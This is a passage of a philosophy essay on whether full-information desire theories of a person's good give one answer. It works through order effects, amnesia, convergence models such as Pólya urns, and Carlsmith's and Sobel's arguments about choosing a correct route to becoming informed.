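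Loeb also pointed out that the number of times a person goes over the information can affect her reaction, for instance by making her bored, bitter or indifferent. This is a problem for Brandt, who asked for repetition without saying how much. Campbell answers that amnesia makes every repetition feel like the first, just as someone who cannot remember seeing a film cannot be tired of it. This prevents boredom while the informed self is living the life, but when she compares lives, she remembers them all. Campbell argues only that it is questionable whether she would tire of remembering a life, since she never tires of the life itself.

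### Comparing lives two at a time

Campbell's own proposal keeps the amnesia but changes what the informed self judges. She can enter any of the person's possible lives as often as she likes, and after leaving one she accurately remembers how each moment felt at the time. She then compares the lives in pairs and decides which was more satisfying, meaning which felt better overall from the inside. A life gets two points for each comparison it wins and none for each it loses. If she still can't tell which was more satisfying after repeated visits, each life gets one point.

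The scoring deals with near-ties, such as when she can't tell whether life *X* or life *Y* was more satisfying, or whether *Y* or *Z* was, but is certain that *X* was more satisfying than *Z*.

| Life | Against *X* | Against *Y* | Against *Z* | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *X* | – | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| *Y* | 1 | – | 1 | 2 |
| *Z* | 0 | 1 | – | 1 |

The totals put *Y* between the other two, although she could not distinguish it from either. If the lives really fall on a single scale of satisfaction, this ranking is closer to the true one.

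Campbell expects different informed selves to agree about such a ranking. If several people could relive one woman's afternoon of tasting ice cream exactly as she experienced it, they should all be able to tell which flavour she enjoyed most, because her enjoyment is part of the experience. He thinks a lab rat might be able to do this by pressing levers. Disagreement would be a sign that someone's memory or attention had failed. So it would hardly matter whether a theorist informed the fifty-year-old or her younger self, since both would give the same ranking.

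His argument is persuasive about satisfaction, if satisfaction is a single quantity that people can detect. But a full-information theory is about what the informed self would want, and Campbell says explicitly that this self might not want the most satisfying life. Becoming a serial killer might satisfy someone more than anything else would, but most people probably wouldn't want that for themselves even if they knew it. Two informed Adas could agree exactly on how satisfying the convent would be and still disagree about whether to enter it.

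The agreement arises because the informed self has something to detect, like the time in Enoch's example of the watches. Full-information theorists can use Campbell's reason for expecting agreement only if they also accept that satisfaction, not desire, is what counts. Campbell presents his ranking as an account of how well a life goes from the inside, which he distinguishes from well-being as a whole.

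### A mind with room for every life

Rosati called the informed self an Ideal Advisor. She thought full-information theories are attractive partly because they offer the hope of a bird's-eye view, a standpoint from which a person could take in all the points of view they would have in their different possible lives. She objected that such a standpoint might not belong to anyone in particular.

Norlin gives the example of a choice between a life of sympathetic attention to others and a life of resolute obtuseness. Someone who chooses the obtuse life is choosing to stifle some of her sensibilities. The choice therefore differs from one between liquorice and peach ice cream, which it resembles at first, because eating liquorice ice cream does not change a person's tastes.

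1. To appreciate a life fully, a person has to have the sensibilities that go with it.
2. Some lives go with sensibilities that one person cannot have at the same time.
3. An adviser who fully appreciated all of them would have to take on each set of sensibilities in turn, like a chameleon.
4. Such an adviser would have no independent personality.
5. Without one, she could not prefer one life to another.

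Murphy quotes a similar claim from Sobel's 1994 paper, that the limits full information removes "play a fundamental role in shaping our capacity to value". Ada cares about some things partly because she has never felt drawn to others. If she felt equally drawn to everything, it is unclear what she would still care about.

Norlin replied that Rosati had not demonstrated that an Ideal Advisor is impossible. On his reading, she could only insist that trying to imagine one leads to "vexing problems". This seems right. The step from the third premise to the fourth is the weak one, since actors take on many characters and still have their own preferences when they go home. Rosati could say that actors only pretend, and that an adviser who really became obtuse would have no self of their own to return to. But the amnesia version gives the adviser a definite self between lives, and showing that this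 self could not survive would take a further argument. Norlin's reply doesn't show that there is only one such self, though he was not trying to.

Campbell conceded that nobody can fully appreciate a sadist's delight in causing suffering and a philanthropist's delight in relieving it at the same moment. But he thought it excessive to demand this, because people easily compare the tastes of chocolate and strawberry even though nobody can fully appreciate both at once. In his view, the informed self also has a perspective like anyone else's, and the lives are her experiences. He granted, however, that she needs a context of choice more when her reactions determine value, as they do for Railton, than when she only judges which life felt better.

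He also considered an adviser who is obtuse whenever she is between lives, and suggested that living from so many perspectives would wear down her obtuseness. It might, but by the same reasoning a thousand obtuse lives could wear down a sympathetic adviser's sympathy. Either way, her character would have changed, and her preferences at the end might depend on how many lives of each kind she lived and which came last.

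Rosati had argued that if becoming informed changes a person's motivations, she may have no reason to accept what her informed self wants for her. Beaulieu (1997), in *The normative authority of our fully informed judgments*, argued that these changes are beneficial and that an adviser with enough memory can appreciate differing viewpoints. Memory helps with the objection that the adviser cannot hold two lives in mind at once. She can remember how the convent looked to the nun and how the bond market looked to the trader, but she still needs some set of concerns to judge between the two lives, and a better memory does not determine which concerns to use.

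Calling the changes beneficial is circular in the same way as requiring a benevolent adviser. And more than one change could be beneficial. Noggle imagined that he might want to live as an ascetic and meditate if he became more spiritual, or to leave philosophy for an MBA if he became more worldly. Each could be an improvement on his present character by its own standards.

Noggle used this example to ask which personality traits an ideal observer should have. A theorist can define correct beliefs as true ones without mentioning anyone's good, but correct traits have no comparable definition. Defining them as the traits that lead a person to want what enriches her life would again be circular. To stay neutral, the observer would have to consider the options with every personality and ideology the person could acquire. Noggle suggested that the observer could then follow the strongest preferences.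 But comparing the strength of an ascetic's preference with that of an aspiring executive's requires a common unit, and this method would favor zealots over people who want things calmly.

### No informed self, or several

Critics of full-information theories argue for two different conclusions, that there is no informed Ada and that there are several. There is none if Rosati's chameleon cannot prefer anything, or if nobody like Ada could live all the lives and stay sane. In terms of *W*(*p*, *F*, *r*), this means that no admissible route *r* could bring the person *p* to all the facts *F*. There are several if Ada's informed selves at twenty and fifty want different things, or if she would want different things as an informed ascetic and as an informed executive. In that case, at least two routes could bring her to all the facts, and the resulting desires differ.

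Campbell quotes an argument of Velleman's that supports the second conclusion. Velleman argues that many different changes to Ada's psychology might let her know everything, and the resulting versions of her might not want the same life. Carlsmith makes a similar point about enlarged minds. The serial version of the theory is harder to classify. Strictly speaking, an Ada who entered the convent after a career in trading isn't fully informed, because she never learned what it is like to enter at eighteen. A theorist who counts her as informed enough has to say the same about the Ada who lived the lives in the opposite order.

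The theory faces very different problems if a fully informed Ada is impossible than if there are several. On Lewis's influential account of counterfactuals, an "if" sentence about something impossible is trivially true. So if a fully informed Ada is impossible, it is true both that she would want the convent and that she would want to avoid it. The theory would then count everything as good for Ada, even cherry pie, which she is allergic to. If there are several informed Adas, they might disagree about the convent but all refuse the pie, so the theory could still give a verdict on the pie.

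A theorist who fears that there is no informed Ada can require her to have less information. Norlin pointed out that Rosati's arguments apply only to theories on which the informed self knows all there is to know about her options. He thought Rosati might accept a theory on which the person knows everything she is capable of knowing. Murphy (1999), in *The Simple Desire-Fulfillment Theory*, goes further and gives up the informed self altogether.

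That would make it easier for an informed Ada to exist, but there could still be more than one. Ada may be able to come to know either the convent or the trading floor from the inside, but not both. She could then know as much as she can in two different ways, each leaving out something the other includes. She might want to stay in the convent if she had learned all she could there, but want to keep trading if she had learned all she could about trading.

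## The case that a person's informed desires converge

A defender of full-information theories can admit that order and wording sway people while they are learning, because her claim is about the desires they end up with. The professor who had the weekend first and the one who had the dinner first disagree after one of each, but they might agree after a thousand of each, or after thinking hard enough about what they had learned. In Brandt's theory the most promising source of agreement is repetition, and in Railton's it is a body of stable facts about the person. Michael Smith, in *The Moral Problem* (1994), expected agreement to come from trying to make one's desires coherent.

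### Repeating the facts

Brandt took his mechanism from psychotherapy. As Sennett tells it, Brandt noticed that many kinds of treatment confront patients with facts about the things they want. He held that people's actions always depend on their current desires, so a confrontation that changed what patients did must have changed what they wanted. He kept this part of the treatments and dropped the rest, which Sennett thought illegitimate.

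Suppose a man fears all dogs because one bit him when he was six, and he repeatedly and vividly reminds himself how seldom dogs bite. If each reminder removes 40% of the fear that remains, ten reminders leave 0.6¹⁰ of his original fear, or about 0.6%. Another man starts with half as much fear because he met plenty of friendly spaniels before a dog bit him. After ten reminders, he has about 0.3% of the first man's original fear. The reminders have almost eliminated the large difference in fear that came from whether the spaniels or the bite came first.

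This case is easy because every reminder pushes the same way, but the professor is attracted to both Los Angeles and Harvard. In the earlier example, each experience moved his attitude 40% of the way to a target, which was 1 for a weekend in Los Angeles and 0 for a dinner at Harvard, and he would move if he ended above 0.5. Suppose he alternates weekends and dinners forever. A weekend takes his attitude from *x* to 0.6*x* + 0.4, and a dinner multiplies the result by 0.6, so a full round takes him from *x* to 0.36*x* + 0.24. Each round therefore shrinks the gap between two professors who start with different attitudes to 36% of its previous size.

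| Round | Start at 0.1: after weekend | after dinner | Start at 0.9: after weekend | after dinner |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.460 | 0.276 | 0.940 | 0.564 |
| 2 | 0.566 | 0.339 | 0.738 | 0.443 |
| 5 | 0.622 | 0.373 | 0.630 | 0.378 |
| Eventually | 0.625 | 0.375 | 0.625 | 0.375 |

Brandt's mechanism works to the extent that the starting point stops mattering. But the professor's attitude never settles. From the second round on, after every weekend he wants to move, and after every dinner he wants to stay, however many of each he has had. To get one answer from him, we would have to decide which experience comes last, and Brandt's instructions don't specify that.

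The swing would disappear if each experience had less effect than the one before. Suppose the *n*th experience moves the professor 1/*n* of the way to its target. His attitude is then the average of all the targets so far. If a weekend comes first, his attitude runs 1, 0.5, 0.67, 0.5, 0.6 and 0.5. If a dinner comes first, it runs 0, 0.5, 0.33, 0.5, 0.4 and 0.5. Both sequences settle at 0.5, so neither the first experience nor the last affects where he ends up.

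The professor ends up exactly indifferent because he has equal numbers of weekends and dinners. That is a little awkward, but with two weekends for every dinner he would settle at two-thirds and move. A theorist who relies on averaging therefore has to say how often the informed self should review each thing. The proportion of weekends also has to settle down. If the professor had one weekend, then ten dinners, then a hundred weekends, and so on, his attitude would keep swinging between about 0.09 and 0.91.

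The effects of successive experiences must not shrink too quickly, either. Suppose the first experience moves him 40% of the way, the second 20%, the third 10%, and so on, halving each time. Starting from 0.5 and alternating weekends and dinners, he settles at about 0.58 if a weekend comes first and about 0.42 if a dinner does. He stops changing his mind, but his final view depends on which experience came first. The steps have to shrink towards zero so that the last experience doesn't matter, but their sum has to grow without limit so that the starting point doesn't matter. The steps 1, 1/2, 1/3, ... meet both conditions, while 0.4, 0.2, 0.1, ... never add up to more than 0.8.

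The fiftieth dinner would plausibly move the professor less than the first, but I know of no reason why human desires should fade at a rate in the right range, and it would take experiments to find out whether they do.

Brandt conceded that some desires are "so firmly learned at an early age" that no amount of repeated information extinguishes them, and he classed these as rational. That label seems odd for the craving of Sennett's compulsive eater, but the craving is compatible with convergence, because a desire that no information removes will remain whichever route the eater takes.

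New desires are a bigger problem for convergence. Brandt also counted a desire as rational if his procedure would produce it, but removing old errors does not determine which new desires will form. Once the man has lost his fear of dogs, he might want a spaniel, want to breed greyhounds, or go on living happily without a dog.

### Facts about the person

Railton's example is Lonnie, a traveller who feels miserable in a foreign country and craves a tall glass of milk. He doesn't know that he is dehydrated, or that milk is hard to digest and would make him worse. His informed self, Lonnie-Plus, knows this, and also knows how distasteful Lonnie would find clear liquids and how quickly they would help. So Lonnie-Plus would want Lonnie to want clear liquids.

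Railton called the facts behind such a verdict its reduction basis. They are the facts about a person and his circumstances that his informed self would combine with general knowledge to decide what to want for him. Lonnie's include his dehydration, his present tastes, his ability to acquire new ones, and which drinks he can get. Railton held that these facts make it true that clear liquids are good for Lonnie and explain why Lonnie-Plus would recommend them. He compared Lonnie-Plus to an ideally informed physicist who judges that a sample of uranium has a one-in-five chance of decaying at a certain rate. The laws of physics explain her judgement, not the other way round.

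This complicates Shemmer's picture of a theory that identifies a person's good with whatever a procedure produces. If Lonnie-Plus is responding to facts that already determine what is good for Lonnie, then two versions of him who disagree cannot both be right. In this case they would hardly disagree, because milk would upset Lonnie's stomach regardless of the order in which Lonnie-Plus studied digestion and dehydration.

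But Lonnie wants to feel better throughout, and he learns from the facts only how to do so. Zhuang pointed out that clear liquids are a means to health, and asked what the reduction basis would be for something good in itself. In Zhuang's example, David is also miserable abroad and thinks of turning on the radio, which has only boring news. He doesn't know about a music festival near his apartment. If he is already a fan of music, we can infer from his present desires that he would want to go. If he has never listened to music, whether he would want to go depends on what he would come to like.

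Zhuang worries partly that an observer might be unable to tell what David's informed self would want, and Railton could reply that there may still be a fact about it. A more specific threat to convergence is that David might be disposed to love music if he first heard it among friends, and to find it tedious if he first heard it alone. Both dispositions could be stable facts about him. The professor in the numerical example also has a fixed constitution, since his starting attitude, the two targets and the 40% rate are all given, yet he can end up with different attitudes. So a stable reduction basis supports a single answer only if the facts in it would lead to the same desires by every route.

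Railton was aware of this, and in a footnote he asked whether the informed self and the psychology of desire are definite enough for his purposes, and sketched two ways to begin an answer. We often know how a person's desires would respond to a small change in belief. If Lonnie learned what milk would do to him, for example, he would no longer want to act on his craving. A large change in belief can consist of many small ones. So if "order of change is not in the end significant", Railton suggested, we might extrapolate from small changes to full information. He called this assumption "a big 'if'", and it is the one that critics of convergence deny.

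Railton also suggested that beliefs and desires vary together. People who want very different careers or styles of life usually have very different beliefs, and their desires tend to become more similar as their beliefs do. If full information fixes all of a person's beliefs, it might therefore fix most of her desires. This correlation is some evidence for his suggestion, but people also adopt beliefs that suit what they already want, and friends pick up both beliefs and desires from one another. Desires could also become more similar without becoming identical. Railton added that the content of the informed self's beliefs is definite "at least, given a choice of language", which leaves Velleman's question about wording open.

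Railton thought that ordinary experience already brings people's desires closer to what they would want if fully informed, through what he called the wants/interests mechanism. He continued Lonnie's story to illustrate this. Lonnie gives in, drinks the milk and feels much worse. Passing a small shop, he notices a sign for 7-Up, drinks two bottles and starts to recover. The next time he falls ill abroad, he looks for 7-Up or, failing that, a local lime soda or even the mineral water he used to scorn. After several trips, he wants clear liquids when he feels like this and has an aversion to milk.

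Milk makes Lonnie feel worse regardless of what he believes about it, so trial and error would tend to turn him against it whatever he wanted at first. Railton did not claim this was guaranteed, and said that people often live out their lives without recognising some of their most basic interests. How Lonnie feels afterwards is also less helpful in choosing between drinks that both work. If he had first passed a sign for mineral water, he might have become devoted to that instead. This hardly matters for drinks, but it would matter if two careers or two religions could each satisfy him.

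### Settling in different places

Lonnie buys more 7-Up because it worked last time. The Pólya urn is a mathematical model of this kind of reinforcement. The urn starts with one red ball and one blue ball. Someone draws a ball at random, puts it back with another ball of the same colour, and repeats this forever.

Suppose red balls stand for thoughts in favour of Los Angeles and blue balls for thoughts in favour of Harvard. The share of red balls represents how much the professor wants to move. Each draw is a thought he dwells on, and dwelling on it makes similar thoughts more likely to occur to him later.

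The share of red balls settles down in every run, apart from a set of runs whose total probability is zero. An extra ball makes less difference as the urn fills up. Once there are 1,000 balls, for instance, one more changes the share by less than a thousandth. However, nothing draws the share back to one half. If the urn holds *N* balls and a share *p* of them are red, there are *pN* red balls and the next draw adds another with probability *p*. The expected share after the draw is therefore

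(*pN* + *p*) / (*N* + 1) = *p*.

Where a run settles depends largely on chance in the early draws. In the first two draws, the probability of two reds is 1/2 × 2/3 = 1/3, and the probability of two blues is the same. One of each can happen in two orders, each with probability 1/2 × 1/3 = 1/6, for a total of 1/3. In general, after *n* draws every number of reds from 0 to *n* is equally likely, so the long-run share of red is equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1. If the first ball is red, the odds are 3 to 1 that red will end up with more than half.

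One professor could thus settle at 0.2 and another at 0.8, although they began with identical urns and followed the same rule. They differ in how often they have considered each side, but neither has ignored anything, because in practically every run both colours keep coming up forever. So even if a person's desires would eventually stop changing, it does not follow that there is one answer to what she would want.

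The result reverses if each ball goes back with another of the opposite colour. A surplus of red then makes the next added ball more likely to be blue, and practically every run settles at half red and half blue. Some people are more like this second urn, in that they tire of whatever they have had most of, or look for the case against a plan as soon as they notice that they like it. Acquired tastes work more like the first urn, since people who enjoy opera tend to hear more of it and learn to enjoy it more.

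### Making desires coherent

Deliberation, as well as experience, can change what a person wants. Hubin (1999), in *Converging on values*, set out Smith's conditions for full rationality, which are that a person has no false beliefs, has all the relevant true ones, and deliberates correctly. For Smith, the most important part of deliberating correctly is looking for a more coherent and unified set of desires. Hubin gave an example in which this seems to make desires converge. Two people each want their friends to flourish but have no such desire for strangers. When they try to unify their desires, they find no difference between friends and strangers that they are willing to call relevant, and both come to want everyone to flourish.

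Making a person's desires coherent can even change what they want for its own sake. In another of Hubin's examples, a man who loves dangerous sports learns how much they frighten his family, and he alters his love of danger because he cares more about not frightening them.

Smith thought that all possible agents would end up with the same desires if they were fully rational, whatever they wanted at the start. In his words, "reason itself determines the content of our fully rational desires". If he is right, one person would also end up with the same desires by any route to full information. After a single experience, the professor who started with the dinner and the professor who started with the weekend are two agents with different desires, but those differences would not affect what they finally want. One person's desires could converge in this way even if different people's desires did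 not, so a full-information theorist needs much less than Smith claimed.

Smith also made more depend on convergence than she has to. He held that if the desires of rational agents would not converge, there are no normative reasons, meaning considerations that justify acting one way or another. Sobel (1999) replied in *Do the desires of rational agents converge?* that people would then have no reason to avoid pain, or to choose an ice cream they like over one that disgusts them, and he found this hard to take seriously.

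Sobel first asked what it means for desires to converge. If you and I both want you to get the larger slice of cake, we want the same outcome. If each of us wants the larger slice for himself, we share a desire in a different sense, the one Smith meant. Differences of taste seem to refute Smith, since full information would hardly make everyone prefer beer to wine. He answered that a person's preferences are part of her circumstances. Someone who prefers beer can agree that he would have reason to visit a good wine bar if he preferred wine.

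The answer works for tastes but not for what the philosopher Allan Gibbard calls ideals. Gibbard dislikes spinach but would be willing to eat it if he came to like it, whereas he opposes cruelty even for the case where he wants to be cruel. Sobel concluded that Smith needs rational agents to agree on which preferences are tastes and which are ideals, and then to agree on the ideals. Some ideals are personal. A woman may now want herself to dress fashionably even if she stops caring about fashion, without thinking it irrational for others to dress as they please. Full convergence would require her to lose that ideal or discover that every rational person shares it. Ideals of this kind may matter most to a person when she chooses a life.

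Smith's evidence for convergence was that moral argument tends to produce agreement, and has resolved disputes that once looked as entrenched as today's. Sobel objected that much historical agreement had other causes. People often argued from false premises, addressed those in no position to object, already shared a moral vocabulary, or were persuasive for reasons unrelated to the quality of their arguments. Smith would need cases in which people from radically different cultures came to agree because of facts and logic. Even that would not be enough, because the claim covers every possible agent, and so, as Sobel remarked, we could not make ourselves right by killing dissenters.

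A blog post, *convergence ethics and a priori* (2005), defends Smith by comparing desires with a priori beliefs, which we can justify without observation. It argues that we have as much reason to expect convergence among maximally coherent sets of desires as among maximally coherent sets of a priori beliefs. The comparison will persuade only those who are confident that the beliefs would converge. Desires also differ from beliefs in that a coherent set of mathematical beliefs can still be false, whereas a desire-based theory has no standard beyond coherence by which a set of desires could be mistaken.

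Several of these objections do not apply to a theory of one person's good. Hubin suggested that if actual people converged, it might be because of their shared human nature and not their rationality. That would be a problem for Smith, but a full-information theorist can rely on human nature, as long as the professor keeps it on every route to full information.

Hubin's underdetermination thesis is a bigger problem for her. According to this thesis, there is at least one set of desires from which a person could reach two different sets without making a rational error in either case. Hubin thought this was almost certainly true, because the same particular desires can fit under different general ones, much as different theories can fit the same observations.

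His own example of untidy desires illustrates it. Someone wants to eat strawberries, raspberries and oranges, but not blackberries or tangerines. If he changed two desires, those about blackberries and oranges, he would want all the berries and no citrus fruit. If he instead changed those about blackberries and tangerines, he would want all five fruits. One might favour the second result because a single principle covers it, but wanting no fruit at all is just as simple, though it takes three changes. Somebody has to decide how much simplicity matters, and Hubin asked what error the man was making in the first place. The thesis requires only one such case, so it does not prove that the professor's own desires are underdetermined, but it does mean that coherence alone cannot guarantee that they are determinate.

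Thirty years after the book, Smith (2024), in *Rethinking the Moral Problem*, called its attempt to establish convergence a failure. He imagined two excellent philosophers, Shinger and Shcanlon, who each examine the other's premises and reject them for reasons they find satisfactory. One ends up a utilitarian, and the other a contractualist, who bases morality on principles for living together that people could justify to one another. Smith could not say which of them reasoned from credible premises without already knowing what ideal reasoners want, which was what he had set out to discover.

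Smith's new argument starts from what it takes to be an agent. Agents form beliefs about how to get what they want, and act on them. An ideal agent does what he has most reason to do, and would still have done it if things had been somewhat different. But his present desires could lead him to undermine what he will want later, and other people could get in his way. Being powerful enough to dominate them would not solve the second problem, because he might easily have been weaker. Smith concluded that ideal agents must want everyone to have the capacities to gain knowledge and satisfy their desires, and must want not to interfere with anyone's use of those capacities unless that use would itself interfere with others. All possible ideal agents would share these two desires, and an agent without them would be open to criticism.

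Smith deferred the proof that this is the best conception of an ideal agent. Even if he is right, the convergence is limited. He now accepts that ideal agents may lead very different lives apart from their two shared desires, and that the same agent may choose differently at different times. He wrote that he had been wrong to demand more. The professor can help people and leave them alone in either city, so the shared desires don't settle whether he should move. Smith's present view therefore no longer implies agreement about most of what makes up a person's own good.

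### The psychology that convergence needs

Unless the professor's desires follow a rule under which order never matters, such as adding up fixed amounts, every route would lead him to the same desires only if he met several unusual conditions. His experiences would have to affect him less and less, but not so quickly that first impressions became permanent. In the long run, every route would have to give him the same mix of things to dwell on. His growing attachment to one option could not keep leading him to more experience of it, unless something that does not depend on the route corrected him. And if he made his desires coherent, there would have to be one best way to do so, which he could find whatever he desired at the time.

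Some of this is easy to believe. Most experiences do affect people less with repetition, and a theorist might stipulate the mix if she can justify her choice. The assumption about attachment is harder to accept, because people commonly seek out more of what they have come to love and get better at loving it.

The assumptions are also more plausible for some choices than for others. Railton predicted that different people would agree most about what is desirable where they are most alike, as in their basic motives, and where trial and error works well. The same two conditions make it more likely that one person's routes to full information will lead to the same desires. Lonnie's thirst stays much the same whatever he reads, and he soon feels the effects of a bad drink. Ada's need for food and sleep is similar, but the attraction of the convent is not. It may develop only in someone who has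 already lived there for years, and a nun who is content with her life has no comparable discomfort to show her that she would have been just as content on the trading floor.

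## Attempts to single out one correct way of becoming informed

A full-information theorist can accept that different ways of becoming informed would leave Ada wanting different things, and still hold that only one way counts. If *c* is the correct way, Ada's good depends on *W*(*p*, *F*, *c*), and what she would have wanted after becoming informed in some other way is irrelevant to it. The theorist then has to explain what makes *c* correct.

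Carlsmith distinguished three ways to single out one route to becoming fully informed. A theorist could specify the route without mentioning the person's attitudes, choose the route the person actually favours, or choose the one she would favour if she were idealized, meaning better informed and improved in whatever other ways the theory requires. Carlsmith found problems with all three.

Singling out a correct way of becoming informed would be easy if people's ultimate values were stored in one place. Carlsmith imagined a robot whose programmers have written "maximize paperclips" into a slot in its design. They could teach it anything in any order, then check that the instruction hadn't changed. But they would not need to ask what a better-informed robot would want, because they could read the slot. Carlsmith assumed that people have no such slot, and that the point of consulting an informed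 self is to get definite values out of someone whose present values are muddled. A theorist who consults an informed self for this purpose cannot reject a way of becoming informed on the grounds that it changes the person's real values, because on her view the real values are whatever the correct way produces.

### Leaving the person's attitudes out

What counts as full information doesn't seem to depend on anyone's attitudes, and there are two good reasons to want it. First, it prevents mistakes about means. In Carlsmith's example, Alfred takes his new puppy to the park to make it happy, not knowing that it is an unfeeling robot built by aliens. If he knew, he would see that the trips don't serve what he cares about. Second, if nothing is good independently of what people want, a person who has all the facts can't put off a decision on the ground that she might still learn something relevant.

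These are reasons to have the facts, but not to learn them in one particular way. Alfred loses his illusion whether he learns about robots before or after parks, and every complete way of learning the facts ends with the same facts.

The facts may also fail to settle conflicts among a person's desires. In another of Carlsmith's examples, Francene prefers a holiday in New York to one in San Francisco, San Francisco to Los Angeles, and Los Angeles to New York, and she keeps paying to swap one ticket for the next. Once she notices that she is losing money, she has a reason to break the circle by reversing one of the three preferences. Each reversal would put a different city first. Carlsmith supposed that she would settle on New York, but the losses give her no reason to prefer it to the other two.

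Theorists therefore tend to add requirements, such as that the informed self be calm, imaginative, empathetic or free of bias. Carlsmith asked why the informed self should judge in a cool hour and not a hot one. Calm would help Ernesto, who in Carlsmith's example is trapped under a boulder and will die unless he cuts off his own hand. But suppose that Brandt's professor, grieving at a colleague's funeral, realises how much he would miss his other colleagues if he left Harvard. Someone who calls his grief a bias must think that it exaggerates how much his colleagues should matter to him, which is a judgement about his good.

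A theorist might borrow standards from fields where people can check their answers. If simple theories in physics are more often true, perhaps the informed self should also favour a simple set of desires. Carlsmith objected that the success of simple theories in physics gives no reason to favour simplicity where there is no independent truth to get right. Physicists trust simplicity because simple theories have often proved correct, but a set of desires can't be proved correct if there are no right answers to compare it with.

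### Why improve a watch?

David Enoch's "Why Idealize?" (2005) raises this problem in a general form. As Sobel recounts the argument, someone who uses a watch to tell the time has reason to charge its battery and have its mechanism cleaned, because the time does not depend on the watch and a watch in good order is more likely to show it correctly. If the watch's reading determined the time, even a watch with a dying battery would be right, and she would not have this reason to repair it. Full-information theorists think informed desires determine what is good, so they can't recommend those desires as better detectors of what was already good.

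Enoch also considered whether informed desires might be preferable because they fit our judgements about particular cases better than actual desires do. He thought that many theories could fit those judgements equally well, and that a theory needs more than fit in its favour. The philosopher David Lewis had appealed to ordinary practice, since people who are unsure whether something would be good for them often try to imagine it more fully. Enoch answered that people do this because they believe, rightly or wrongly, that there is an independent fact to discover.

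Enoch concluded that desire theorists face a dilemma. They have a natural reason to give authority to actual desires, but that would make cherry pie good for the man with the allergy. Informed desires give better verdicts, but the only good reasons for preferring them assume that some things are good for people whatever they want. He exempted theorists who want to revise the ordinary notion of value instead of describing it, and Sobel points out that several prominent theorists, including Brandt and Railton, had presented their theories as revisions.

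Enoch asked why theorists should idealize people's desires at all. A similar question arises about why they should choose one route to full information over another. If two routes both lead to all the facts, a theorist can't choose the one that produces better desires unless she already has a standard for judging desires. The exemption for theorists who revise the notion of a person's good doesn't help her much here, because she can build any route into the new notion and another theorist could build in a different one.

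### Knowing what an option would be like

Sobel replied that Enoch had missed the most obvious reason for informing people. In one of his examples, a woman desperately wants to marry her high school sweetheart, not knowing that they are incompatible and that the marriage would fail. She wants the marriage as she falsely imagines it, and the fact she is missing is about what the marriage would be like. Sobel concluded that a theorist can prefer desires that respond to an option as it really is without presupposing anything about which options are good.

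Sobel's careful ice cream test supports this. The testers vary the order of tasting, clean their palates between flavours and make sure they are equally hungry for each one. They can do this without knowing which flavour will win, so they are not rigging the test to favour one. He added that full information would be a strange choice for someone who wanted to rig the result, because it is so hard to know what a fully informed person would want.

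If he is right, some routes are better than others because they give a more accurate picture of the options. Varying the order can also correct for the effects of order. Suppose that with a clean palate a tester would give vanilla 6 and pistachio 5, but a trace of toothpaste takes two points off whichever flavour comes first. The order then decides which flavour wins a single test. If vanilla comes first, pistachio wins by 5 to 4, and if pistachio comes first, vanilla wins by 6 to 3.

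| | Vanilla | Pistachio | Convent | Trading |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Score if tried first | 4 | 3 | 7 | 8 |
| Score if tried second | 6 | 5 | 9 | 3 |
| Average | 5 | 4 | 8 | 5.5 |

The toothpaste lowers both averages by the same amount, so they correctly show that the tester likes vanilla better by one point. This works because the toothpaste soon wears off and leaves her tastes as they were.

The other two columns give Ada's scores for two lives. As before, the convent is a relief after trading, and trading seems frivolous after the convent. The convent has the higher average. But the actual Ada is choosing her first adult life, and as a first life trading scores higher, by 8 to 7. Averaging can't remove the effect of the earlier life as it removed the effect of the toothpaste, because half of the scores describe a life that Ada isn't being offered, such as entering the convent as a retired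 trader.

Using only the scores for first lives raises problems. One informed Ada can't live two first lives without amnesia, which brings back the problems from section three. If two informed Adas live one each, the 7 and the 8 come from different people, who may be using different units. Rosati's *Persons, Perspectives, and Full Information Accounts of the Good* (1995) begins with choices of this kind, such as the choice between a religious and a secular life. She asks how we are to compare the loves and hates we would have "as the different persons we would become".

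Sobel acknowledged the difficulty in a footnote about first kisses. Someone who has had many kisses can't experience another as she would a first kiss. He also wrote that his reason for idealizing loses force to the extent that a procedure can't give the person an accurate forecast of her options. His defence is therefore most convincing for a choice between ice cream flavours, where tasting one barely affects how the next one tastes, and less convincing for a choice between life in a convent and life on a trading floor.

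Even an accurate forecast may allow several ways of becoming informed. Sobel's standard would exclude a film that made the professor's commute look worse than it is, but it would allow both "45 minutes each way" and "a fortnight a year", since both are accurate. It also doesn't clearly exclude brainwashing, because someone could give Ada a perfectly accurate picture of the convent and then brainwash her into wanting to be a nun. Sobel could say that her desire would then be a response to the brainwashing and not to the convent, but he would need some way of telling the two apart, and accuracy alone does not provide one.

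Carlsmith observed that theorists usually want idealization not only to correct mistakes but also to turn a person's conflicting desires into a coherent set. The philosopher Dale Dorsey complains more generally that both critics and defenders of idealization have overlooked how different its roles can be. Sobel's argument gives theorists a reason to correct a person's picture of her options, but no way to decide how Francene should break her circle of preferences, since she may know exactly what all three cities are like. Enoch has since rejected Sobel's reply in *Idealizing Still Not Off the Hook*.

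### The route a person already trusts

If Ada's own attitudes determine what is good for her, it seems natural to let them also determine how she should become informed. The professor might trust what he thinks after a night's sleep and a long walk, and distrust anything he decides just after a good dinner. A theorist who adopts his preferences can favor the cool hour because he trusts it, without having to defend it as objectively better. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who writes about how to give artificial intelligence good aims, moved toward this view when he proposed consulting what we would want if, among other things, we were more the people we wished we were.

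This option deals with hidden value judgements by making them the person's own. But people have conflicting attitudes about how to make up their minds, just as they do about where to live. The professor may favour spreadsheets on Monday and his gut feeling on Tuesday. If asked which day's opinion better represents him, he may answer differently depending on the day. Carlsmith doubted that most people have any settled plan for working out their values, and suspected that what they would do could depend on the weather or what they had for breakfast. He compared the situation to that of a group that can't agree on how to vote and is told to settle the matter by voting in the best way.

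Even a person with one clear preference about procedures may wonder why it should overrule her other preferences. Carlsmith gives the example of Harriet, who wants her co-worker to fail and suffer but wishes she didn't. Most of us would side with her second desire, but if both are simply desires of hers, a theorist needs a reason to give priority to the desire about a desire. Sobel notes that Smith had made a similar complaint about theories in Hume's tradition, which Smith thought had no grounds for favoring such a desire over a stronger one.

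A further objection is that this option does not allow a person to be mistaken about which procedure to use. Suppose the professor has always trusted spreadsheets to make his decisions, then finds that following one carefully would lead him to give up his oldest friendship. He might reasonably take this as a sign that he should not decide everything by spreadsheet. But if the procedure he favours determines what is good for him, giving up the friendship is good for him, and he is wrong to hesitate. The theorist could let him revise the procedure in light of everything else he cares about, but she would then have to say how he should weigh the friendship against the spreadsheet, which is another question about procedure.

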